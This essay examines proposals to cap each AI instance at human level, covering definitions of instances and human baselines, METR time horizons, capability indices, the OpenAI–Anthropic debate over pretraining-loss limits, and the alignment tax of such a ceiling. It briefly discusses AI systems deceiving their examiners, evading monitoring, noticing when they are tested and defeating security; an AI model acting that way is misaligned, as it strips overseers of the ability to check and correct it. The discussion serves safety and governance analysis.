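# Competitive pressure against capping each AI instance at human level

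## What a per-instance ceiling is and why it has been proposed

A per-instance ceiling limits how capable any single running copy of an AI model may be, but not how many copies may work together. If it were set at human level, meaning roughly the ability of a skilled human professional, developers could pursue superhuman results through large groups of cooperating copies while keeping each copy weak enough for people to test and understand. The idea belongs to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. The main doubt about it is commercial, because developers compete for customers and investment, and one that accepted the ceiling would be competing against rivals that could still run more capable copies.

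### Models, instances and collectives

A model is a trained network, in effect a very large file of numbers that a developer produces once, at great expense. An instance is one running copy of that model, with its own task and context (the text and data it is working from). Instances that divide up work and exchange results form a collective.

Suppose a drug company rents a thousand instances of one model to work as a collective on finding a treatment for a lung disease. One instance directs the research and divides up the project. A few hundred read the published literature, others search genetic data or propose molecules, and some only check the others' work for mistakes. Under a human-level ceiling, the instance proposing molecules could be about as good as a capable medicinal chemist but no better, and the one planning the clinical trial could be about as good as a capable trial statistician.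 The ceiling would not limit what the thousand instances achieve together, or stop the company from renting a million next year.

Systems roughly like this exist. An agent is an AI system that acts on a task, usually with software tools. In *The Virtual Biotech*, a project at Stanford University, a "Chief Scientific Officer" agent receives a scientific question, assigns parts of it to specialised scientist agents and combines their results. In one application, more than 37,000 agents worked through the outcomes of 55,984 clinical trials, looking for genomic features of drug targets associated with success. In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery*, James Zou, who built the system, described how the chief agent organises teams for work ranging from finding targets to designing molecules and clinical studies. The project is evidence that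 large collectives are practical, but it provides no evidence about ceilings because nobody capped its agents at human level.

AI instances are easy to multiply because software copies perfectly. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, point out that an operator can copy an AI system's accumulated memory along with its code, and can start, halt and resume copies as needed. The operator may also already have the hardware to run them, since the machines used for training can be reused. An older forum post, *How large of an army could you make*, estimates how much work they could do from the number of operations X that training took, the number of days Z that it lasted, and the number of operations Y that one copy needs for a year's work. The training hardware performs X/Z operations a day, so after training it can produce X/(YZ) years of work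 a day. With the post's guesses for 2050, that comes to about a million copies, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person. The particular figure is unreliable because it is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, but the structure of the estimate explains why a single human-level model would probably lead to a very large human-level workforce soon afterwards.

### Which kind of superintelligence the ceiling forbids

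In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways for a system to exceed human intelligence, which are summarised in the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all, somewhat as people can do things that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. Bostrom's definition, as given in the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, requires its overall performance across many very general domains to vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system, which rules out today's corporations and research fields.

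A human-level ceiling forbids quality superintelligence in any single instance but permits collective superintelligence. Whoever writes the ceiling has to decide whether it also limits speed, because an instance that reasons as well as a good chemist but a hundred times faster is at human level in the quality of its reasoning and far above it in speed.

The three forms are good at different things. A collective does best when members can work on parts of a task in parallel, and it improves when it gains members or is better organised. *Are corporations superintelligent* gives the example of companies, which can engineer a whole smartphone or run thousands of coffee shops, as no single person could, provided the work can be divided into pieces that one person can handle. Extra members help much less when the work can't be divided this way.

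Bostrom also held that each of the three forms could eventually build the others, so all three have the same reach in the long run. This is encouraging for a ceiling, because a capped collective might in time achieve anything an uncapped mind could. But that includes designing an uncapped mind. The ceiling would therefore never become a technical limit, and developers would have to keep choosing it as the means to break it improved.

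### The argument for a ceiling

Deliberately limiting a system is an old idea. Bostrom includes "stunting" among his methods for controlling a dangerous AI, which means restricting its intellectual faculties or the information it receives. *Superintelligence 13*, the notes on that chapter, points out that it may be hard to stunt a system enough to make it safe while leaving it useful, and that a strong system may infer a great deal from very little information. The per-instance ceiling offers a way around this difficulty by keeping each instance stunted and relying on many instances together to be useful.

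Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. People can test and understand a mind of about their own ability. Such a mind would struggle to deceive its examiners for long and could not defeat a major company's security alone, so developers can study it, catch its failures and retrain it.
2. A large enough group of such minds, running fast and working together well, can outperform humanity in science, in the economy and in war.
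3. So superhuman results do not require any member that people are unable to evaluate.

A critic of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* made nearly this argument. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. The critic's counter-example is to train an AI about as clever, cooperative and decent as the critic's own friends, then run billions of copies at a hundred times human speed. As precautions, each instance would run for a limited time, newer instances would watch older ones, and instances would filter their inputs slightly differently so that one manipulation would not work on them all. The critic claims only that this is possible, and proposes no rule to keep developers at that stage. The critic expects them to move on to faster, smarter and more unified minds, because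 billions of human-level copies are probably not the most efficient route to superintelligence.

Genewein and colleagues support the second premise, although they were not arguing for a ceiling. They consider millions or billions of human-level instances, each running orders of magnitude faster than now, and find it hard to argue that the result would fall short of superintelligence even if every individual system stayed at human level. They count a system as superintelligent only if it reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem. They take "human level" to mean the median person on most cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than a skilled professional. Human groups gain a lot from the diversity of their members, and the premise depends partly on how far copies of one model, given different instructions, would gain in the same way. Genewein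 and colleagues leave that question open.

The argument is weaker in its next step, because being able to evaluate every member of a group does not make the group safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that safety is not compositional, meaning that a system of agents can be unsafe even when each agent in it is safe. The proof constructs pairs of agents that are safe on every input when alone and unsafe when connected. These pairs are little evidence of how often ordinary collectives would go wrong, but they do show that testing one instance thoroughly is not enough to declare a million of them safe. A further, practical worry is that a billion instances talking mostly to each other, at a hundred times human speed, would be operating in conditions very different from those in which anybody tested the first one.

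Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that general ability may first appear in groups of agents that each lack it, so safety work should be directed at groups. They propose controlled markets for agents, with audits, reputations and oversight of what the agents exchange. A per-instance ceiling would not remove the need for any of this work, but the people doing it could at least count on understanding each agent.

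### What the nearest proposals would limit

None of the best-known proposals in this area is a human-level cap in the strict sense.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo comes closest in his description of the collective, though he proposes no cap. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo (2020) expects that anyone who trains an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like ability, will have strong incentives to copy it many times and let the copies share what they learn. He compares this collective with a single system that can do just as much intellectual work. The collective might be easier to interpret, since its members have to pass information in some standard language, though designers could let them exchange data at any rate. It might also pursue goals less single-mindedly, or competition among its members might push the whole toward dangerous behaviour. Retraining it could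 be harder, because it is difficult to tell how much each member contributed to a joint result. Ngo concludes that much depends on how the members are trained and that, for a given training method, it is unclear which system to prefer.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler had earlier envisioned many systems in place of one mind. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a growing set of systems that each perform a bounded task, including the task of developing new services, and that together reach a superintelligent level. Drexler bounds each system's task but sets no limit on its skill. For example, he thinks superintelligent systems with broad knowledge of the world would be best at translating languages, and a human-level ceiling would forbid such systems.

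In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, the most explicit recent call to limit individual agents, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose that developers deliberately restrict each agent's capabilities, tools, information and computing budget, and get broad competence by combining agents. An agent that is narrow in this sense may still be close to perfect within its small area. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats limits on a system's autonomy, generality or intelligence as a research direction. It gives the example of a self-driving car that outperforms any human driver but poses a negligible risk of loss of control because driving is all it does. Some advocates of restraint want hard limits on the computation used to train each network and on how fast it runs. This is closer to a cap at human level, although it restricts inputs, and the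 resulting ability has to be inferred.

The human-level ceiling is stricter than most related proposals, and the evidence for those proposals does not necessarily apply to it. As of December 2026, no AI developer has announced such a ceiling, and current models already exceed people at many tasks. The late-2026 proposals for "pacing the frontier" would slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, but they would not hold instances to human level.

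### The competitive objection

If two developers have the same hardware, data and talent but only one accepts the ceiling, the other can still run as many instances, organise them the same way and sell the same service. It can also make each instance better. Unless being able to do this is worthless, it ends up with the better product. Customers who pay for results move to it, and investors follow. A developer that foresees this can refuse the ceiling at the start. One that has already accepted can drop the ceiling when sales suffer, or keep it in name and evade it, for instance by defining human level generously.

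Exceeding the ceiling may be worth a good deal. Ngo argues that parts optimised together work together more efficiently than separate individuals, so he expects a person with a brain twice as large to be much more intelligent than two ordinary people collaborating. Communication among members also adds overhead to a collective. Hyland and colleagues, who favour bounded agents, concede that commercial incentives have so far favoured a single product that covers many uses and improves predictably with scale, and that these incentives have drawn AI labs around the world into a race. The objection that competition would undermine a cap is about as old as the idea of stunting, or limiting an AI's capabilities. *Superintelligence 13* warns that an unconstrained AI may overtake a controlled one as soon as somebody else is less careful. A commenter on *Bounded AI might be viable* adds that persuading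 the leading labs would not be enough, because many others will soon be able to build powerful systems and one of them will do so.

Drexler is the main dissenter. He thinks developers adopt safety strategies more readily when the strategies fit the direction AI development is already taking, as bounded services do. He argues that these services already provide whatever a risky self-modifying agent could offer, so there is remarkably little incentive to build one. That may be right about services, but it does little to support a human-level ceiling, because his approach lets a developer sell the best translator in the world and the ceiling would not. Part of his point still applies to the ceiling, since a buyer of drug candidates cares about the candidates rather than how clever each instance was. If a task splits well enough, a capped collective might come so close to an uncapped one that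 few customers would switch.

The objection is therefore right about the direction of the pressure but doesn't establish its size. Judging the ceiling first requires defining what counts as one instance, and which human, on which tasks, sets the level. Only then can anyone estimate the alignment tax, which is what a developer gives up in performance, money or time by choosing the safer system. Would a company with rivals, customers and investors accept that loss on its own? If it promised to, could outsiders check that its model stays under the ceiling? If no company would go first, could rivals agree to move together, and could governments enforce the agreement, including across borders and on models that anyone can download? If these measures worked at first, would they keep working as the gain from breaking the ceiling grew?

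## Choosing what to cap: defining an instance and human level

Anyone drafting a per-instance cap has to decide where one instance ends, which people to use as the standard for human level, and how to measure whether a model exceeds it. Developers under commercial pressure will tend to prefer the loosest answer to each question.

### Where one instance ends

One running copy of a model is easy to identify in a single chat, but developers often run models in ways that make it hard to tell where one copy ends and another begins.

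Suppose a bank asks a coding agent to rewrite its payment software. The agent splits the job among forty helper agents, each with its own context, and merges their work, so the bank sees one assistant and one finished program. If each helper counts as an instance, the ceiling allows any number of them, provided none is a better programmer than a skilled person. If the whole product counts as one instance, the developer breaches the ceiling as soon as the helpers together outperform one skilled programmer. That definition would therefore ban the collectives that the ceiling is supposed to allow.

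Counting helpers separately makes sense only if people can follow what the helpers send each other. Ngo pointed out that designers could let the members of a collective exchange data at any speed. Helpers that exchange raw internal numbers instead of readable messages would be hard to examine one at a time, so it would be reasonable to count such a group as one instance.

A developer can also run the same question many times in parallel and keep the best answer. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a math problem on each try. If the tries are independent and a reliable checker picks out correct solutions, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. The model is a weak mathematician on any single try, so a ceiling applied to each try permits it. But the 100 tries and the checker together may be well above human level, in which case a ceiling applied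 to the whole system forbids it.

Repetition probably helps less in practice than this calculation suggests. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports a GPT-5 agent's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra tries help with the mixed third. They might also lead to success on some of the tasks the agent always failed, because METR normally runs each task only six times, and a model with a 5% chance of success per try would fail all six about 74% of the time.

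Outsiders may not be able to tell from a score alone whether a developer had one instance think for a long time or a hundred instances each attempt the problem. OpenAI's o1 reasons at length before it answers, and its scores rise as it gets more computing time. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that, on the usual logarithmic chart, this rise is hard to distinguish from the rise from brute-force repetition.

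A different problem is that memory makes it unclear when one instance ends and the next begins. An agent might manage the paperwork of a clinical trial for six months. Its context fills up every day, so each evening it writes notes, and the next morning a fresh copy starts from them. If a fresh context makes a new instance, about 180 instances each do one day's work, and a ceiling based on day-long tasks permits all of them. If the notes make it one continuing instance, the test has to cover a six-month project, on which the same system might exceed the ceiling. The second reading seems closer to the cap's purpose, because memory lets an agent do work that depends on what it has already tried. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

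The definition of human level also has to address speed. METR counts a month of human work as 167 working hours, so an instance running a hundred times faster than a person would finish that much work in about 100 minutes. A cap on quality would allow this if the work were no better than a professional's, but a cap on daily output would not. The output cap would already restrict models that reason less well than people, because METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Any speed limit would be clearer as a separate rule.

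All these arrangements can run on one trained model, so in practice the cap would have to apply to a configuration, meaning the model and its tools, memory, number of tries and time limit. METR already tests models this way, inside a "scaffold" of software that supplies tools and manages the agent's steps.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, say that a definition should still work if companies relabel what they do, that reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it, and that covering something harmless is better than missing something that matters. They are writing about pacing AI by limiting the computing power companies use to improve it, rather than capping instances, but the same requirements apply here. On this basis, a drafter might count as one instance everything that shares a continuing memory,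 a channel people can't read, or a step that picks the best of many tries. The last criterion is the weakest, because a lead agent choosing among its helpers' proposals does much the same thing.

### Which humans set the level

The cap on an instance ought to match the ability of the people who will evaluate it, because the case for the ceiling is that people can evaluate a mind of about their own ability. This favours the level of a skilled professional over that of the best human, even though developers would presumably prefer the higher bar. In a drug company's collective, for example, an instance that proposes molecules would be useless if capped at the level of the median worker, who has no training in chemistry. If it were as able as a skilled medicinal chemist, it would be useful and many people could check its work. An instance that matched the best medicinal chemist alive would be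 more useful still, but hardly anyone could check its work.

The term "skilled professional" still covers a wide range of ability. The people METR pays to attempt its tasks are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They start each task without knowing the project, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor rather than to someone familiar with it. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) adds that top engineers, such as employees of AI labs, would be faster.

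The choice of human baseline can greatly change the result. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a direct test of human level: finding the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as METR's human testers. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, the result was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. But if well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks, the figure drops to 35.9 minutes, according to the sensitivity analysis in *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*.

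The reason is mathematical. In this kind of model, the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length t rises. Write a_M − b_M ln t for the AI model and a_H − b_H ln t for the humans. The two lines cross where

ln t = (a_M − a_H) / (b_M − b_H).

If reliability falls at nearly the same rate for both, the denominator is close to zero, and a modest change in assumed human skill moves the crossing point by many orders of magnitude. The estimated date at which models reach human level moved much less, from early to late 2026. This is reassuring for forecasting but doesn't much help a regulator who has to rule on a particular model.

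More conventional measures have a milder version of this problem. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty in the human completion times. The estimated speed of AI progress barely changed, with doubling times moving less than 10% in every variation, but individual models' scores were less certain. An error as large as the ordinary difference between one person and another would move a model's score by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised scores by 28–47%. METR considers the long-run trend more important than any single model's score, but a ceiling depends on that score.

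### Human level on which tasks

Even with the humans chosen, current AI ability is too uneven for one level to describe it.

AI systems now prove theorems that had been open for decades, so a cap at the level of a skilled professional would already restrict them in mathematics. In other kinds of work, models could still improve before reaching that cap.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Models did worse on work that calls for judgement. METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to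 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). METR included both tasks because they bear on automating AI research, so whether a model counts as "human level at AI research" would depend on whether the test measured engineering or judgement. Models have lagged further behind on physical and visual tasks. In January 2026 METR estimated that the tasks models could handle were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, and only about two minutes long for making real coffee.

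Benchmarks may also overstate how well models perform everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. For the same models, at 80% reliability, the estimates gave task lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Real work is messier and needs more background knowledge, which probably accounts for much of the gap. A developer that wants a looser cap could therefore use its internal data to argue that its model is far below human level, while a critic could use benchmarks to argue the opposite.

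The most sensible way to define the cap is to list the abilities that would let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its examiners, defeating security and doing AI research, and to set a level for each one. A system could then keep most of its harmless superhuman skills. A ban on any ability above human level would rule out even a pocket calculator, because it is better than people at arithmetic. If the cap applied to an average across tasks, a model that was superhuman at breaking into computers might pass because it was bad at unrelated tasks.

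A ceiling on every ability would require developers to roll back some that current models already have, starting with mathematics. The shorter list would spare mathematics but might still cover some of current models' engineering and security skills. Developers would then have to withdraw a model, retrain it to be worse or restrict its configuration. That is harder to ask now than in 2019 or 2020, when Drexler and Ngo were writing, because a human-level ceiling would not have taken away anything customers already had.

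### Task length as the yardstick

Once the drafter has chosen the humans and the tasks, somebody needs a number to compare with the ceiling. METR's time horizon is the obvious candidate because it measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes. The time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that an AI agent will succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. METR fits a curve to each agent's results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer, and reads off where the curve crosses 50%. METR doesn't count the agent's own working time, so speed has no direct effect on the score.

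METR also has a rule about splitting work that would suit a per-instance ceiling. It counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or parallel AI calls could divide them up. Adding instances to such work increases the volume completed but not the time horizon. The rule does not settle the best-of-100 case, in which each attempt is at the whole problem.

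The main problem is that the estimates are imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Under an eight-hour ceiling, neither the developer nor a regulator could have shown from this result whether the model complied. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and the November update includes longer tasks. The horizon also depends on the success rate required. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, horizons at 80% success were roughly a fifth as long as at 50%.

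Equal multiples of task length also don't correspond to equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A cap set between 2 and 30 minutes would separate models that are almost equally capable.

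More basically, a skilled professional has no fixed time horizon, since people finish projects that take years. Whoever writes the rule would have to choose a horizon, such as eight hours or one month, to count as human level, and that choice would be partly arbitrary. The limit would also need a wide safety margin. Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months for the length of tasks that leading models can complete, or roughly a tenfold increase every year, so the 2.3-fold uncertainty about human testers equals a little over four months of progress.

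### A single score from many benchmarks

A capability index combines the results of many tests into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles the statistics behind standardised exams. Every model gets an ability and every benchmark a difficulty, both on the same scale, using the values that best explain all the results together. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests they did take.

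The best-known version is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and advises readers that an absolute score means nothing by itself. A cap of 140 would therefore fall between two AI models but have no stated relation to human ability. A drafter could try to establish that relation by having people take the same tests, but a single scale works poorly for benchmarks that are trivial for people and hard for AI, or the other way round.

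Epoch AI treats a ten-point rise as equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks may only rank models, not show how much better one is than another. This matters less for a ceiling than for measuring the rate of progress, because checking compliance mostly requires knowing which side of a line a model is on.

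An index also isn't fully public if its tests are private. Anthropic adapted Epoch's method for internal use, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*.

### The OpenAI–Anthropic exchange over pretraining loss

The most detailed recent argument over which measurement to use was about pacing, and neither side proposed capping models at human level. It is still relevant to a cap, because pacing and capping both require a measurement that rival developers can share.

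Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the resulting score with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do this for every token in a text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average:

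loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token | preceding tokens).

This quantity is called pretraining loss or log-perplexity. Lower is better, so a limit on it is a minimum that developers agree not to go below.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so we should watch progress in prediction. OpenAI measured 13 of its models on held-out code from its own codebase. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to geometric average probabilities for the correct next token of about 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the mathematical model.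 Pachocki expects another small improvement, to a loss of about 0.68–0.70 (roughly 50%), to bring further transformative abilities, but admits that he doesn't know what they will be.

He also expects current methods of auditing models to get worse as this happens, and models to become more aware of being tested. He therefore proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

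METR's reading of the data made the proposal look urgent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, with loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times faster. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the recent one. The sharp bend might be partly an artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects one and that OpenAI concedes its held-out data is small, though Mowshowitz doubts that explanation.

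Mowshowitz also noticed in the same graph that loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The models people used still became much better, and OpenAI made nearly all of that progress after pretraining, especially through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer addressed this gap in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but named three drawbacks of a limit based on loss. It misses gains from reinforcement learning, and developers could make their loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would also push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what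 people intended. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan's best evidence is a comparison of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal capability index. The loss values below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary. The last column applies a hypothetical limit of 0.89.

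| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | With a loss limit of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | allowed |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | allowed |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | stopped |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so any loss limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would block GPT-4.5 and allow o3, the stronger model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet are a milder example, with nearly equal losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140.

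In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used base-model loss and release date to predict the Epoch index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models (models anyone can download and run) released over 18 months. With loss held fixed, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the open-weight frontier as a whole. A loss limit would therefore at most halve the speed of progress, if the finding carries over to the leading closed models, and Ivanov isn't sure that it does. Halving the speed may be well worth it if the goal is to pace progress, but continued growth would be a serious defect in a fixed ceiling. When Epoch AI launched its index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task a model can handle. At that rate, the time horizon of models held to a constant loss would still grow about 2.6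 times every year.

Comparing developers is harder still. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose the negative logarithms for some sentence add up to 6 for both companies' models. If one model splits the sentence into six tokens, its loss is 1.0, and if the other splits it into eight, its loss is 0.75, though both predicted the sentence equally well. A common per-token limit would therefore bind Anthropic much sooner. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is easy and that they had not made a specific proposal. The adjustment is routine, and Ivanov made one, but it isn't enough, because each company also measures loss on its own data. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that for now only the shapes of the two companies' curves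 are comparable, not their heights. A common limit would have to be measured on a common text that no developer had trained on.

A lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct answers, even between two similar models. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity will not always favour the more accurate model, because it also penalises misplaced confidence. For example, one model might be right nine times in ten, and assign the correct answer a probability of 90% when it is right but only 0.1% when it is wrong. Its average loss is about 0.79. A more cautious model that is right eight times in ten, and assigns the correct answer 80% when it is right and 15% when it is wrong, has an average loss of about 0.56, so perplexity favours it even though it is less accurate.

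Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than this list of faults suggests. Pachocki never proposed using loss alone, and Kaplan wants to keep tracking it alongside a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise gives monitoring and AI's share of development work at least as much weight as the usual performance scores.

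Loss is the weakest available measure for setting a human-level ceiling. It includes no comparison with human performance, and developers measure it before the model has learned to reason at length, use tools or work from notes. It could serve as an early warning that a new base model needs closer testing. The ceiling itself would have to be based on tests that compare the finished configuration with named groups of professionals in each ability the drafter chose to limit. Such tests are slow and expensive. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a single time-horizon evaluation, and it has to pay skilled people to attempt the tasks before it can interpret a model's result.

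## Estimating what the ceiling costs its developer

A developer's losses from accepting the ceiling are an alignment tax. *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020) uses that term for what is lost by insisting on AI systems aligned with human values. According to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, Christiano sees two ways to respond. One is to get developers to accept the tax, by persuading particular companies or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it by improving the safer methods. For a ceiling, reducing the tax means getting more out of instances that can't become more capable, for example by organising them better or running them more cheaply.

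### Performance, development and delay

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike (2022) divided the cost of alignment into three kinds. A performance tax means the safer system does worse at something. A development tax is what the developer spends on making the system safe, including researchers' time, computing and payments for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to make a trained model safe enough to release.

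Leike proposed measuring the performance tax by the extra computing a safer model needs at run time to match the less safe one. If the safer model always has to answer twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. If it needs four tries on a tenth of its tasks, average computing rises from 1 to 0.9 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, a tax of 30%. (Leike puts this case at 40%, apparently without subtracting the single try that the four replace.) The measure suits a ceiling because a developer whose instances are capped would try to catch up by running more of them. But it assumes some amount of extra computing closes the gap. If no number of capped instances can do what one stronger instance does, the tax on that task has no finite value.

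The development tax might be negative, because a developer that has stopped making its instances more capable doesn't need the ever larger training runs its rivals pay for. It would have new expenses, such as testing each configuration against paid professionals, removing abilities that exceed the limit and building software to coordinate large groups, but these are probably smaller. As a rough comparison, Leike guessed that turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, cost 5–20% as much as GPT-3, and that most of this expense did not depend on the model's size.

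The ceiling could shorten or lengthen delays. OpenAI needed about nine months to do this work on GPT-3, and later cut that to three by reusing data and code. Leike expected such savings to run out once models took on tasks too hard for people to evaluate, because the old training methods would then stop working. Under a human-level ceiling, individual instances should never reach that point, so the developer could keep reusing what works. But every change to an instance's tools, memory or number of tries creates a new configuration to test.

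So nearly all the cost that matters is in performance.

### A gap that widens every year

Most safety measures reduce performance by a roughly fixed fraction, and some don't reduce it at all. Raters preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the raw GPT-3 with 175 billion, so for most customers that alignment work was a net gain. A human-level ceiling, by contrast, puts its developer further behind each year, because human ability hardly changes while rivals' models keep improving.

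The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150 and is used here only as a stand-in for the ceiling. Ten months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 162.5, slightly above the trend. If the trend continued, a developer that had frozen its instances at GPT-5's level when it was released would be 28 points behind the best model after two years and 42 after three. The distance between the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5 is also 28 points.

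If five points still correspond to about a doubling in the length of tasks a model can handle, rivals' instances would be able to finish tasks about seven times as long as capped instances could after one year, and nearly fifty times as long after two.

The trend could easily change. The best models without reasoning training improved by only about 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and at that speed a 14-point gap would take more than two years to open. But the last big change was upward. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that growth nearly doubled in April 2024, and it may be speeding up again. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is getting better at building its successors, and he gives this as a reason to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*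 (2026). The ceiling would also apply to the instances that do a capped developer's own research, so the developer would miss some of this speedup, and its rivals would have stronger researchers as well as stronger products.

Open-weight models would catch up too. According to Epoch AI, the best ones have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January 2026. In the GPT-5 example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 caught up in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5's release, with a score of about 151. From then on, the frozen developer's customers could have got an equally capable instance for the price of running it.

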